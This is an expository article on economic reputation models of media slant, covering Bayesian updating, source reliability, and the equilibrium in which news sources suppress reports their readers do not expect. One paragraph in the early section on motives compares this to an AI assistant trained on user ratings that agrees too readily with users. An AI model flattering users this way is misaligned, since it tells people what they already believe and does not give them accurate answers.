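# Reputation models of media slant, in which readers judge a source by its agreement with their prior beliefs

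## The question and the basic concepts

Reputation models of media slant are economic models of a news source whose readers cannot easily check its reports. Slant here means a systematic tilt toward one side of a question in how a source turns facts into reports. Because readers judge the source partly by how well its reports fit their prior beliefs, a source that wants to look accurate has a reason to report what they expect. In the standard model, from Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro's *Media Bias and Reputation* (2006), the source slants its reports even if every reader wants only the truth.

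Suppose a newspaper reports that a laboratory has achieved cold fusion, a room-temperature nuclear reaction that gives off useful energy. A reader who knows some of the history will doubt the story. In 1989 researchers claimed to have seen the effect in an electrolysis cell with a palladium electrode, but nobody could independently validate the result, according to the University of British Columbia in *Researchers use electrochemistry to boost nuclear fusion rates* (2025). The university's own team has since raised the rate of fusion in palladium by an average of 15 percent, but its reactor used more energy than it produced. The science writer Philip Ball adds in *Has the case for fusion gone cold?* that the new experiment is nothing like the 1989 one and does not vindicate it. The reader therefore has good reason to think the newspaper's story is false. A false story would mean that the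 newspaper had poor information or poor judgment, so the reader will trust its next story a little less.

Readers can judge sources this way without being closed-minded. The same reasoning applies to politics, where readers start from different beliefs. Chicago Booth's *Spin Cycle*, a plain-language account of Gentzkow and Shapiro's work, gives the example of a reader who thinks the American military takes great care to spare civilians. That reader will be sceptical of an outlet that reports deliberate attacks on civilians, while a reader who thinks the opposite will be sceptical of an outlet that denies them. Each ends up with a like-minded source and sincerely believes it is the more accurate one. In one survey, nearly 30 percent of conservatives but under 15 percent of liberals thought they could believe all or most of what Fox News told them.

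### Readers, owners or neither

Outlets may slant their news toward their audiences for several reasons. One is that owners or journalists have an agenda and will give up some profit or pay to move their readers' opinions. Another is that readers have a taste for confirmation, meaning they enjoy reports that support their beliefs regardless of how accurate they think the reports are, and outlets sell them what they enjoy. Mullainathan and Shleifer's *The Market for News* (2005) presents the best-known model of this kind. Gentzkow and Shapiro explain slant without either motive. In their model, readers want the truth and owners want profit, but profit depends on a reputation for accuracy, and readers who cannot check the facts think sources that agree with them are more accurate.

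Gentzkow and Shapiro (2006) estimated in *What Drives Media Slant?* that readers' preferences account for roughly 20 percent of the variation in slant among American daily newspapers, and that the owner's identity explains far less. This is evidence against the owner's agenda as the main cause of slant, at least for those newspapers. It does not help much in deciding whether slant comes from readers' taste for confirmation or from newspapers' concern for reputation, since slant would follow readers' views either way. The distinction matters in practice because better means of checking the news should reduce slant that comes from a concern for reputation, but readers who simply enjoy agreement may have no use for them.

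The same question arises for an AI assistant trained on users' ratings. A user who cannot check an answer may rate it by how plausible it seems, which depends on what the user already believed. If the assistant agrees too readily, the reason might be that users like agreement, or that they want correct answers but cannot recognise them.

### Bayes' rule, signals and reports

The reputation argument rests on Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence. The rule is easiest to use with odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. The new odds equal the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) derives this form of the rule from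 the definition of conditional probability.

Suppose the reader of the cold fusion story gives the discovery one chance in 1,000, or odds of 1 to 999. She thinks the newspaper would run the story with probability 0.9 if the discovery were real and 0.05 if it were not. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.05 = 18, so the odds rise to 18 to 999, a probability of about 1.8 percent. She now thinks the discovery is about eighteen times more likely than before, but she is still about 98 percent sure that the newspaper got it wrong. To decide how far to lower her opinion of the newspaper, she should apply the same rule again, with the newspaper's quality as the claim in doubt.

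Slant is easier to explain with a question that has two possible answers, or states of the world, R and L. R might be that a tax cut raised employment and L that it did not. The reader's prior, θ, is the probability she gives to R before seeing any news, here 0.65. The source receives a private signal, r or l, which economists call noisy because it is right only with probability π = 0.7. In state R, the source gets r seven times in ten and the misleading l three times in ten, and in state L the reverse.

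If the reader could see the signal itself, r would raise her probability of R to

θπ / [θπ + (1 − θ)(1 − π)] = 0.455 / 0.56 ≈ 0.81,

and l would lower it to 0.195/0.44 ≈ 0.44. The unexpected signal is thus just strong enough to change her mind about which state is likelier.

However, the reader sees only the source's report, which may differ from the signal it received. Let the source's slant, σ, be the probability that it reports r after receiving the unexpected l. With σ = 0.5, the source reports r with probability 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85 in state R and 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65 in state L. The likelihood ratio of an r report drops from 2.33 to 1.31, and a reader who knows about the slant raises her belief in R only to 0.71. A report of l is as informative as it would be from an honest source, because this source never reports l without having received it, so it still lowers her belief to 0.44.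 But she sees l on only 22 percent of occasions, compared with 44 percent for an honest source.

### Equilibrium

That calculation assumed the reader knows how much the source slants. Economists justify this assumption by looking for an equilibrium, in which the source reports in the way that is best for it given what readers infer, and readers infer correctly given how it reports.

Suppose that readers take every report at face value, so that r moves them to 0.81 and l to 0.44, and that the owner's only aim is to make them believe R. The owner will then print r whatever the signal, so r carries no information and readers are wrong to move to 0.81. Face-value reading and constant r reports therefore do not form an equilibrium. Now suppose that readers ignore r and stay at 0.65, but would still treat an l report as evidence against R if one appeared. Neither the owner nor the readers have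 a reason to change, so this is an equilibrium, but readers learn nothing from the newspaper.

A real owner would seldom go that far. *Media Bias in the Marketplace*, a survey of the theory by Gentzkow, Shapiro and Stone (2014), analyses an outlet that has an agenda but must announce its reporting policy in advance. In that model, even a monopolist with no interest in profit stops short of total slant, because people would stop reading and the owner would have nobody left to persuade.

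In equilibrium, readers know that the source slants and discount its reports by the right amount, but they still lose some information.

### Why noise never helps a reader who wants the truth

A source with σ = 0.5 in effect tosses a coin whenever it receives l, and prints r if the coin lands heads. Its report is what information theory calls a garbling of the signal. *Learning from a Mixture of Information Sources* (2026) defines one signal as a garbling of another if a random rule can produce it from the other without further information about the true state. The statistician David Blackwell proved in the early 1950s that one signal is a garbling of another exactly when every Bayesian decision maker does at least as well with the original in every decision. *Multi-agent decision making* (2026) notes that added noise can therefore lower expected utility but never raise it.

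One half of the proof needs no mathematics. A reader who has the honest signal can toss the coin herself and then act as she would have on the slanted report, so the honest signal is at least as useful to her.

In the running example, a reader without any news who has to pick the more likely state picks R and expects to be right 65 percent of the time.

| Slant σ | Probability of R after an r report | Probability of R after an l report | How often she picks the true state |
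|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.81 | 0.44 | 70% |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.44 | 67.5% |
| 1 | 0.65 | no l reports | 65% |

An honest source is worth five percentage points to her. Slant of one half halves that value, and complete slant eliminates it. A reader with a prior of 0.8 would lose nothing from slant, because she would pick R even after an honest l, so even honest news has no value to her in this decision.

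This result makes slant harder to explain. If readers want the truth, an outlet that could commit to printing its signal would attract more of them by doing so. Gentzkow and Shapiro address this difficulty by arguing that the outlet cannot make such a commitment. Readers never see the signal, so they cannot tell an honest r from a slanted one, and a slanted outlet can promise honesty as easily as an honest one. Gentzkow and colleagues treat this as the exception among demand-side explanations. They argue that rational readers who prefer more information to less will usually get undistorted news, unless sources care about their reputation and cannot commit to the truth.

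### Distortion and selection

So far the source has slanted by reporting the opposite of what it learned, but most slanted news does not do this. After American troops fought a battle in the Iraqi city of Samarra in 2003, three outlets opened their stories very differently. Fox News reported that US forces had killed at least 54 Iraqis and captured eight others while fending off ambushes on their convoys. The New York Times reported that commanders meant the killing of as many as 54 insurgents to serve as a lesson, but that Iraqis disputed the toll and predicted more anger against America. Al Jazeera's English-language site reported that the commanders admitted they had no proof of the 54 deaths, and that the only corpses at the city's hospital were civilians', including those of two elderly Iranian visitors and a child.

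Gentzkow and colleagues use these openings to separate two forms of bias. Distortion means misstating what the source knows. If Fox had reported that there were no civilian corpses at the hospital, or Al Jazeera had reported flatly that the troops killed no insurgents, at least one outlet would have been distorting. Selection means choosing among true facts when there is no room for all of them. The survey groups it with coarse summaries under the name "filtering". Only Fox mentioned the eight captives, only the Times the angry reaction and only Al Jazeera the hospital. The number they shared was "at least 54" in one story and "as many as 54" in another.

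The survey counts some omissions as distortion. An outlet that sits on a scandal in the party it favours, and acts as though it had nothing to report, is distorting because it withholds information it could have passed on at no cost. Selection can also slant a story heavily without any false statements. Mullainathan and Shleifer imagine two stories about a rise in unemployment from 6.1 to 6.3 percent. One, under a headline about fears of recession, gives the new rate and the number of newly unemployed but leaves out the old rate. The other, under a headline about a turnaround, mentions a rise of just 0.2 percent and never gives the level. Each quotes an eminent economist or strategist who supports its interpretation.

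Gentzkow and colleagues know of no systematic evidence on whether distortion or filtering is more common, though they think it clear that filtering plays a large role. Distortion normally garbles the source's information, so by Blackwell's result no reader gains from it. It can be harmless, as when a source always adds the same amount to a figure and a reader who knows this subtracts it. Two filtered selections from the same facts usually cannot be ranked in this way, because each contains something the other lacks. Gentzkow and colleagues therefore define bias only by comparison, as one outlet being to the right or left of another, and do not treat a selection from the middle as special.

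Selection also gives readers a reason, unrelated to enjoyment or reputation, to prefer like-minded news. Suppose a voter leans right and would vote for the left only on strong evidence. If she will read only a one-line endorsement, she does best with a right-leaning newspaper, because it endorses the left only when the evidence is strong. She is delegating her decision to an editor who would weigh the facts as she would. Gentzkow and colleagues trace the idea to the political scientist Randall Calvert, and it probably explains some of the like-minded reading that people attribute to prejudice. It cannot explain why an outlet with evidence for L would report R, because that voter too would be better off with an honest report. Gentzkow and Shapiro's model is about this kind of misreporting.

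## How a reader infers quality from agreement

Suppose for now that every source reports its signal honestly, so the reader only has to work out how good the source is. Gentzkow and Shapiro allow for two types. A high-quality source always knows the true state and reports it. A normal source has only the noisy signal from the earlier example, with π = 0.7. Only the source knows its type. Its reputation, λ, is the probability the reader assigns to its being high-quality, which starts at 0.3 here.

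### What one report reveals

To apply Bayes' rule to the source, the reader needs to know how often each type would send the report she has just read. A high-quality source reports r whenever R is true, which she thinks has probability θ. A normal source reports r if R is true and its signal is right, or if L is true and its signal is wrong. The likelihood ratio in favour of high quality after an r report is therefore

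θ / [θπ + (1 − θ)(1 − π)],

and after an l report it is

(1 − θ) / [θ(1 − π) + (1 − θ)π].

With θ = 0.65, these ratios are 0.65/0.56 ≈ 1.16 and 0.35/0.44 ≈ 0.80. Reputation rises from 0.30 to 0.33 after the expected report and falls to 0.25 after the unexpected report, l. The changes are small because the reader expects even a high-quality source to report l 35 percent of the time, compared with 44 percent for a normal one.

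A reader with no opinion (θ = 0.5) learns nothing about the source from one report, since both ratios are 1. As her prior strengthens, the ratios move apart. Dividing the top and bottom of the first by θ gives 1/[π + (1 − π)(1 − θ)/θ], which rises with θ because (1 − θ)/θ falls. The second becomes 1/[π + (1 − π)θ/(1 − θ)], which falls as θ rises. The stronger the reader's prior, then, the more an expected report raises the source's reputation and the more an unexpected one lowers it. This result is Lemma 1 of Gentzkow and Shapiro's 2006 paper.

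A reader with θ = 0.95 puts the source's reputation at 0.37 after an r report and at 0.06 after an l report. (The full model keeps θ below π so that news can change readers' decisions, but the inference works for any prior.) The l report costs the source about four fifths of its reputation, but it lowers her belief in R only from 0.95 to 0.83, so she still thinks R is much more likely than L.

One report can lower a source's reputation much more than it can raise it. However sure the reader is of R, one expected report cannot multiply the odds of high quality by more than 1/π ≈ 1.43, which would take this source's reputation to 0.38. Being right is only weak evidence of high quality, because normal sources are right 70 percent of the time. A wrong report rules out high quality, and a reader who is nearly sure of R is nearly sure that an l report is wrong. She is still not biased for or against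 sources in general. She expects the small gain about 76 percent of the time and the large loss about 24 percent, so the reputation she expects the source to have after the report is, on average, the 0.30 she started with.

### What a second report adds

The reader learns about the world and the source from the same report, so she tracks the probabilities of all four combinations of state and quality. Before any report, she treats state and quality as independent, so state R with a high-quality source has probability 0.65 × 0.3 = 0.195. When a report arrives, she multiplies each probability by the chance of that report under that combination, then rescales the four results to add up to one. The table follows the reader with θ = 0.65 through one or two reports on the same question, assuming that a normal source gets a new, independent signal each time.

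| | Before | After r | After l | After l twice | After one r and one l |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R, high-quality | 0.195 | 0.332 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| R, normal | 0.455 | 0.543 | 0.331 | 0.154 | 0.650 |
| L, high-quality | 0.105 | 0 | 0.254 | 0.395 | 0 |
| L, normal | 0.245 | 0.125 | 0.415 | 0.451 | 0.350 |
| **Belief in R** | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.65 |
| **Reputation** | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0 |

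One l report now lowers her belief in R to 0.33, compared with 0.44 if she knew the source was normal, because this source might never be wrong.

A second l report raises the source's reputation above its level before the first. The first report made the reader think L more likely, so she expects the second, and a high-quality source never contradicts itself. The confident reader, with θ = 0.95, needs three l reports in a row before the source's reputation recovers. It goes from 0.30 to 0.06, then 0.16, then 0.33, while her belief in R falls to 0.83, 0.65 and 0.40. A good source can therefore win over a sceptical reader by persisting, but only if its signals are independent. A newspaper that prints the same informant's story three times adds no evidence after the first, and readers often cannot tell whether two stories have separate evidence behind them.

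If the source reports r once and l once, it cannot be high-quality, so its reputation drops to zero. The two reports cancel out, and belief in R returns to 0.65. The order of the reports does not matter, because each multiplies the same four numbers by the same factors either way.

Order does matter to a reader who remembers only the two totals at the bottom of the table and treats them as independent. If she reads r and then l, she ends with a reputation of 0.15; if she reads l and then r, she ends with 0.21. Both should be zero. After the r report, for example, all her confidence in the source depended on R being true, but she has forgotten this by the time the l report arrives. She also can't update correctly if she later learns the truth. Suppose she has read one l report and then learns that L is true. According to the full table, she should raise the source's reputation from 0.25 to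 0.38, but her two totals don't contain the information she needs to do so.

Most people are probably closer to this forgetful reader. A full table covering every combination of answers to 300 yes-or-no questions would need about 10^90 entries, while 300 separate beliefs need only 600 (Pilgrim, Sanborn and colleagues, 2024, *Confirmation bias emerges from an approximation to Bayesian reasoning*). The paper gives the example of Alice, who has no view on vaccines until her neighbour Bob starts telling her each week that they are dangerous. Each warning worries her a little more, so Bob seems more reliable and she gives his next warning more weight. When the news later reports that vaccines are safe, she reasons that she and Bob cannot both be wrong, forgetting that her belief and her trust in Bob came from the same conversations. In the paper's simulations, this kind of forgetting is enough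 to produce several behaviours that psychologists call confirmation bias, including a reluctance to give up early beliefs. Full joint updating produces only the harsher judgment of sources that disagree.

### Outcomes and expectations

Philosophers and psychologists study this inference as the problem of source reliability. Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2018), in *How good is your evidence and how would you know?*, compare two ways of estimating how good a source is. An outcome-based estimate compares the source's past reports with what turned out to be true. An expectation-based estimate, the kind the reader in the example has been making, compares the source's reports with what the reader currently believes.

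Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2024), in *Knowledge through social networks*, illustrate the outcome-based method with a new pregnancy test. The manufacturer tries it on many women, waits to see which are pregnant, and counts the correct results and the false alarms. Their example of the expectation-based method is someone saying that the Earth is flat. A listener should treat this claim much as the reader treated the cold fusion story. Outcomes are the better guide, but they are available only if similar questions recur and their answers become known. Nobody can build a record of a witness's accuracy on whether Oswald murdered Kennedy. Much political news has the same problem, since readers may never learn whether a tax cut raised employment.

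Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, examine the two best-known models of expectation-based judgment. In the first, which Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann published in 2003, a reliable source always reports the truth, and an unreliable one answers at random, saying yes with probability a. In the notation used here, a source that reports r then has a reputation of

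θλ / [θλ + (1 − λ)a].

When a = 0.5, this is Gentzkow and Shapiro's honest source with π reduced to 0.5, so that a normal source has no information. Agreement raises a source's reputation only if θ is greater than a, that is, if an unreliable source would agree with the reader less often than a reliable one. If unreliable sources said r 80 percent of the time, an r report would lower a source's reputation from 0.30 to 0.26 for the reader with θ = 0.65. Agreement is therefore weaker evidence of quality when unreliable sources agree with the reader more often, which becomes important once sources can choose what to report.

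In Erik Olsson's 2011 model, the reader has a probability distribution over every degree of reliability, from a source that is always right, through one that guesses, to one that is always wrong. This is more realistic, but it can give badly wrong results if she stores her beliefs about the claim and the source separately, as users of the model usually assume. Suppose she gives R a prior of 0.95, thinks the source is right two thirds of the time on average, and then reads three l reports. If she updates the two beliefs jointly, her belief in R falls to 0.905, 0.864 and 0.826. If she stores them separately, it falls to 0.905 and 0.896, then rises to 0.919, because by the third report she thinks the source is wrong more often than right and so reads its l as evidence for R. These calculations use the same starting distribution as Merdes and colleagues' main simulations.

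Merdes and colleagues tested sequential versions of both models, which discard the link between claim and source, in simulations where the experimenters knew the right answer. Each agent received ten reports from one source about one claim, with 1,000 runs for every combination of source accuracy and base rate (how often claims of that kind are true). For comparison, another agent always assumed that the source was right 66 percent of the time. When the agents began with no opinion about the claim, those that revised their trust in the source ended up with hardly more accurate beliefs than the one that did not. None of the agents could recognise a source that consistently lied.

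Giving the agents the true base rate as their prior helped them judge the source, especially when the base rate was extreme, but it helped them less in judging the claim. When the source was very accurate and the base rate extreme, Olsson's agent did worse than the agent with fixed trust, because it relied so heavily on its expectations that it almost ignored the reports. These results apply to agents that forget the link between claim and source, and do not show that a reader who kept the full table would do as badly.

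Merdes and colleagues have a separate objection to full joint updating. They argue that revising trust is redundant, because a reader who considers all the reports at once reaches the same belief about the claim as one who revises her trust along the way. Pilgrim and colleagues answer that a reader can carry the joint probabilities forward without keeping every past report. Their answer seems right for a newspaper, which reports on many subjects, because what the reader learned about it from the tax story affects how much she should believe its next story about a war.

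Judging evidence by how well it fits expectations can also divide people who start out agreeing. In Hahn and colleagues' 2024 simulations, all agents began with a belief of 0.5 in the same claim and received noisy evidence about it. When agents didn't communicate, some groups that revised their trust ended up with members almost certain that the claim was true and others almost certain that it was false, which never happened in groups with fixed trust. Early evidence, which is partly luck, gives each agent an opinion, which the agent then uses to judge later evidence.

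People judge sources in roughly this way. In two experiments, participants rated a source as more reliable after it made a claim they expected (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018, *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*). A single scale of reliability may be too simple, though. *The Bias-and-Expertise Model* (2025) separates a source's bias from its expertise. A reader who blames a surprising story on bias should expect the source's errors to favour one side, rather than go in every direction as they would if the source were ignorant.

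### The charge of circularity

One objection is that the reader judges the source by the belief that the source is supposed to correct. Suppose she gives R a probability of 0.95, but L is true. A high-quality source is certain to report l, and its reputation will fall to 0.06. A normal source will also report l 70 percent of the time, but 30 percent of the time it will mistakenly report r, and its reputation will rise to 0.37. The normal source's reputation after one report therefore averages 0.16, which is higher than that of the high-quality source, because the high-quality source always loses reputation for reporting correctly.

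Ignoring plausibility would also be an error. To leave the source's reputation at 0.3 after a report she thinks is probably false, the reader would have to believe that high-quality sources publish falsehoods as often as normal ones. Pilgrim and colleagues attribute this defence of using plausibility to Jonathan Koehler, who argued in 1993 that a rational reader should take her prior beliefs into account when she evaluates evidence. They give the example of a scientist who seems to detect something travelling faster than light and would be sensible to check the equipment before giving up the theory. Most such surprises are mistakes. The confident reader who is wrong about R errs because her prior is bad, and the same rule would help her judge sources on questions where her confidence is justified.

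The circularity does become an error if she counts the same report twice. With θ = 0.95, an l report should lower her belief in R to 0.83. Suppose she first uses the report to cut the source's reputation to 0.06, and then uses this new reputation to decide how far to believe the same report. Her belief in R falls only to 0.88. She has discounted the report twice for the same reason, because the calculation that gave 0.83 already allowed for the chance that the source was normal. The psychologists Lord, Ross and Lepper made a similar criticism of the subjects in their 1979 experiment on capital punishment. They accepted that people could judge new studies by what they already knew, but objected when people used those judgments to strengthen the beliefs behind them.

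A reader can also drift toward her prior without any error of logic if she trusts a good source too little. The reader in the example thinks the source is right 79 percent of the time (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7). Suppose the source is in fact high-quality and she reads it on many questions where the answer she expects is true 65 percent of the time. After she reads the reports, her belief in that answer will average 0.68, although it should average 0.65. If the source is instead normal, she trusts it too much and the average is 0.64.

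Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, prove a general version of this result. They consider a reader who thinks reports might come from a different process than the one she has been told about. If errors in both directions are equally likely, her beliefs tilt toward what she already thought likely when the source is more accurate than the process she suspects, and away from it when the source is less accurate. The amount of distrust affects the size of the tilt but not its direction. An outside observer would therefore find it hard to tell a reader who underrates a good source from one who likes to have her beliefs confirmed.

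Distrust does not as easily explain why people on opposite sides would both become more convinced by the same mixed evidence. In the table, one r and one l leave the reader's belief unchanged, whatever her prior. Noor and Yang show that two readers on opposite sides can both grow more confident only if their suspicions about the source differ with their prior beliefs.

Merdes and colleagues conclude that neither of the models they tested can produce a good estimate of reliability from nothing. That criticism seems right, and it is narrower than the charge of circularity. A reader can learn something about a source from agreement, but only as much as her own knowledge of the subject allows. Horner and Onuchic (2026), in *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff*, study a judge who must choose between an expert who knows the truth and a quack who knows nothing, each of whom wants to be chosen. Judges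 with more precise information of their own are more likely to pick the expert, and so to learn the truth. This means that the people who most need a good source are the least able to recognise one. In one of the paper's examples, a judge who knows that Roman numerals had no zero can catch a false authority on Roman history who gets this wrong.

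## Why a source slants its reports to protect its reputation

A source that knows readers will judge it by how well it agrees with them may not want to report its signal honestly. Gentzkow and Shapiro model its choice of what to report as a five-step game between one news source and many readers, who all share the prior θ.

1. The source learns whether it is high-quality or normal.
2. It receives its signal, which may be wrong if the source is normal.
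3. It publishes a report, r or l. A high-quality source reports the truth, but a normal source can report either r or l, whatever its signal.
4. Readers, who have already paid for the news, see the report and choose between two actions. A reader eventually gets a payoff of 1 if her action suits the true state and 0 if it does not.
5. Each reader revises her probability that the source is high-quality. The source's future profit rises with this revised reputation.

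Readers pay before they see a report, so the report affects only later sales. A reader will pay more next time for news from a source she thinks is probably high-quality. Gentzkow and Shapiro support this assumption with cases in which news organisations lost credibility. In 2003, for example, the two top editors of the New York Times resigned after the paper exposed its own reporter, Jayson Blair, for inventing scenes and comments.

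In the simplest version of the game, readers never learn the true state in time to judge the source by it, so the feedback probability μ is zero. Even a little feedback gives the source a reason to be honest, but this case shows most clearly why a source slants its reports.

### Why neither honesty nor constant agreement is an equilibrium

If readers expect honest reports, then in the running example a report of r raises the source's reputation to 0.33 and a report of l lowers it to 0.25. A normal source that receives the signal l therefore does better by reporting r. Readers can work this out too, so they cannot keep expecting honesty, and honest reporting is not an equilibrium.

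Now suppose that normal sources always report r. Only a high-quality source would then report l, so a reader who saw l would be certain that the source was high-quality. A normal source could therefore raise its reputation to 1 by reporting l, whereas reporting r would leave it at 0.22. So always reporting r is not an equilibrium either.

The table shows what happens between these extremes. In each row, readers know how much normal sources slant.

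| Slant σ | How often a normal source reports r | Reputation after r | Reputation after l | Better report for the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56% | 0.33 | 0.25 | r |
| 0.1 | 60% | 0.32 | 0.27 | r |
| 0.20 | 65% | 0.30 | 0.30 | either |
| 0.5 | 78% | 0.26 | 0.41 | l |
| 1 | 100% | 0.22 | 1 | l |

The level of slant is stable only when a source would get the same reputation from either report. This happens when normal sources report r exactly as often as high-quality ones, because a report that both types send equally often is no evidence about which type sent it.

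This condition gives the formula for slant. From the reader's point of view, a high-quality source reports r with probability θ, and an honest normal source does so with the lower probability θπ + (1 − θ)(1 − π). The normal source's errors turn some true Rs into l reports and some true Ls into r reports, but there are more Rs to get wrong. The shortfall is

θ − [θπ + (1 − θ)(1 − π)] = (2θ − 1)(1 − π),

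or 0.65 − 0.56 = 0.09 in the example. To make it up, the source has to turn some of its l signals into r reports. It receives l with probability θ(1 − π) + (1 − θ)π = 0.44, so the share it must misreport is

σ = (2θ − 1)(1 − π) / [θ(1 − π) + (1 − θ)π] = 0.09/0.44 ≈ 0.20.

The normal source thus suppresses about one unexpected signal in five. One can also interpret σ as the share of normal newspapers that would suppress the unexpected story, in which case no newspaper has to choose at random.

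Slant is zero when readers have no opinion (θ = 0.5) and rises with the strength of their prior, to 0.13 at θ = 0.6 and almost 0.29 as θ approaches 0.7. Better information reduces slant because the source makes fewer errors to cover up. If a normal source's signal is right 90 percent of the time, its slant at θ = 0.65 is only 0.08.

### Who loses accuracy

Slant makes the normal source more accurate when R is true and less accurate when L is true. The probability of a correct report rises from 0.70 to 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.20 ≈ 0.76 in state R and falls from 0.70 to 0.7 × 0.80 ≈ 0.56 in state L. Because the reader thinks R is more likely, the gain nearly offsets the loss in her estimate of the source's overall accuracy, which falls only from 0.70 to 0.69.

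The loss is larger for an audience whose prior is wrong. Suppose readers give the expected answer a probability of 0.65 on each of a long series of questions, but it is true only 35 percent of the time. The source slants just as much, because it responds to what readers believe, and its accuracy is about 0.63. These readers most need correcting, but they have no way of noticing the slant.

### Equal reputations

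If readers expected honest reports, they would reward a source for agreeing with them. A normal source would then gain by slanting, so honest reporting is not an equilibrium. In the equilibrium without feedback, normal sources slant just enough to remove that gain, and the source's reputation stays at 0.30 whether it reports r or l. The model is often described as one in which readers reward sources for agreeing with them, but in this equilibrium they do not.

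Readers therefore learn nothing about the source's quality. Its reputation will still be 0.30 after it reports this way on a hundred separate questions. An honest normal source would gradually reveal that it was normal by reporting l too often.

Readers still learn about the world from slanted reports. An r report raises their belief in R from 0.65 to 0.83, compared with 0.87 if all sources were honest. An l report lowers it to 0.31, compared with 0.33 if all sources were honest. The l report lowers it slightly further because normal sources hold back some of their l reports, so a larger share of those that appear come from high-quality sources.

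Real readers seem to think better of sources that agree with them, as the survey on Fox News suggests. This is compatible with the equilibrium if readers differ in their priors, because the two reports earn equal reputations only among the readers the source is trying to please. If a source slants toward readers with a prior of 0.65, a reader with a prior of 0.35 will lower its reputation to 0.21 after an r report and raise it to 0.38 after an l report.

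If reports of r and l earn the same reputation, the source also has no positive reason to use its signal. A normal source could ignore what it knows and report r at random 65 percent of the time. Readers would see the same mix of reports and draw the same conclusions about quality, but the source would be right only 54.5 percent of the time. This too is an equilibrium, and so are many patterns in between. Gentzkow and Shapiro select the most informative equilibrium, in which the source never misreports an r signal. They justify the choice by showing that any chance of feedback leaves only one equilibrium, which approaches the one they select as that chance shrinks to zero. The formula is therefore best read as describing a source whose errors readers can discover, but hardly ever do.

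### Small reputations and enforced honesty

The formula for slant does not contain λ, the prior probability that the source is high-quality. The source starts from the same reputation whichever report it sends, so which report is better for it depends only on the two reports' likelihood ratios. Even a tiny chance that a source is high-quality therefore makes normal sources slant. Gentzkow and Shapiro note that such results are common in models of reputation.

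However, the reputation a source gains by slanting does depend on λ. If λ were 0.01, an honest source's reputation would be 0.0116 after an r report and 0.0080 after an l report. A publisher with a mild dislike of lying, or some fear of a lawsuit, might well forgo a gain that small. Slant is independent of λ only because the model includes no penalty for misreporting.

Gentzkow and Shapiro show in their Proposition 2 that when λ is small, forcing the source to be honest would make it strictly better off and readers no worse off, as long as slant does not vanish as λ approaches zero. This condition is met when there is little or no feedback.

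Honesty would make the source's news more valuable, so readers would pay more for it now. Readers would also start to learn about the source's quality, which would help a high-quality source and hurt a normal one. When λ is close to zero, the effect of this learning is negligible, because the source's reputation stays close to zero after any report. Both types would therefore benefit from honesty through higher current profit. Readers may gain nothing, since a monopolist might raise its price by the full value of the improvement.

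In the running example λ is not especially small, but enforced honesty would still lower a normal source's expected reputation only slightly, from 0.300 to 0.298. A reader who acts on the report would choose correctly 79 percent of the time, up from 78.3 percent. Whether a normal source would gain overall depends on how much readers would pay for that improvement.

It is unclear who could enforce honest reporting. A regulator who sees only the published report knows no more than the reader. One who could also read the newsroom's notes would have to decide what a reasonable editor should have concluded from them, which is often what is disputed.

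### How much depends on the assumptions

The model assumes that high-quality sources always tell the truth. In the equilibrium without feedback, they have no reason to slant their reports to please readers, because both reports earn the same reputation. Gentzkow and Shapiro report that if high-quality sources can also choose what to report, the game generally has several equilibria, but that only the one in which they are honest passes a test of stability.

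The assumption still matters because normal sources copy high-quality ones. If high-quality sources reported r 80 percent of the time, normal sources would have to do the same, and their slant would rise from 0.20 to about 0.55. A whole industry could shift toward its readers' views if its high-quality sources did so first.

The source's knowledge of its own type matters even more. Suppose that no source knows whether it is high-quality, so both types follow the same rule. If all sources misreport a share σ of their l signals as r, high-quality sources report r with probability 0.65 + 0.35σ and normal ones with probability 0.56 + 0.44σ. The two probabilities are equal only when σ = 1. At any lower level of slant, reporting r earns a better reputation, so every source prefers to report it. Without feedback, then, sources that do not know their own quality convey no information. The news in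 Gentzkow and Shapiro's model is informative because high-quality sources know their signals are correct and report them. Assuming that sources know their own quality seems reasonable for a newspaper with a correspondent on the scene, but less so for a commentator whose confidence may be misplaced.

Finally, the model assumes θ is below π so that the news can change readers' decisions. This limit is stricter than necessary in the running example, where a reader with θ = 0.75 would still switch to L after an l report, since it might have come from a high-quality source, but a reader with θ = 0.95 would not. If the source still had to match the frequency of high-quality reports for readers with θ = 0.95, it would suppress 84 percent of its unexpected signals and would be right in state L only 11 percent of the time. Within the assumed range, slant always stays below one half. The model therefore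 explains least about the most opinionated audiences, who have little practical use for the news and must be reading it for some other reason.

### Yes men and nervous managers

Economists studied similar behaviour inside firms before they applied the idea to the media. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, considered firms that judge workers' performance subjectively. If a firm rewards effort by checking whether a worker's findings match what her manager already thinks, it also rewards her for agreeing with the manager. Prendergast showed that a firm may do better to give up incentive pay altogether to keep its workers honest. Ewerhart and Schmitz, in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, replied that a well-designed contract can obtain both effort and honesty. This remedy is of little help to newspaper readers because they do not write contracts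 with their sources.

Brandenburger and Polak's *When Managers Cover Their Posteriors* (1996) studies managers who care about their company's current share price. Such a manager may do what investors think the company should do, despite having better information. Firms can follow investors' prejudice even when a very large number of them face a similar decision and each has private information.

The main difference is that investors judge whether the decision will be profitable, while newspaper readers judge whether the source is well informed. Investors therefore think better of the choice they already favoured. But if normal sources agree with readers too often, readers start to see an unexpected report as a sign of quality. Gentzkow and Shapiro argue that this extra incentive for honesty guarantees an equilibrium in which the news carries some information, a guarantee missing from much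 of the earlier literature.

### Experts who do not know their own ability

In *Reputational cheap talk*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) analyse an expert who wants to seem well informed but does not know how able she is. Unlike the readers described so far, the person who evaluates her always learns the true state. Even so, she often does not report honestly.

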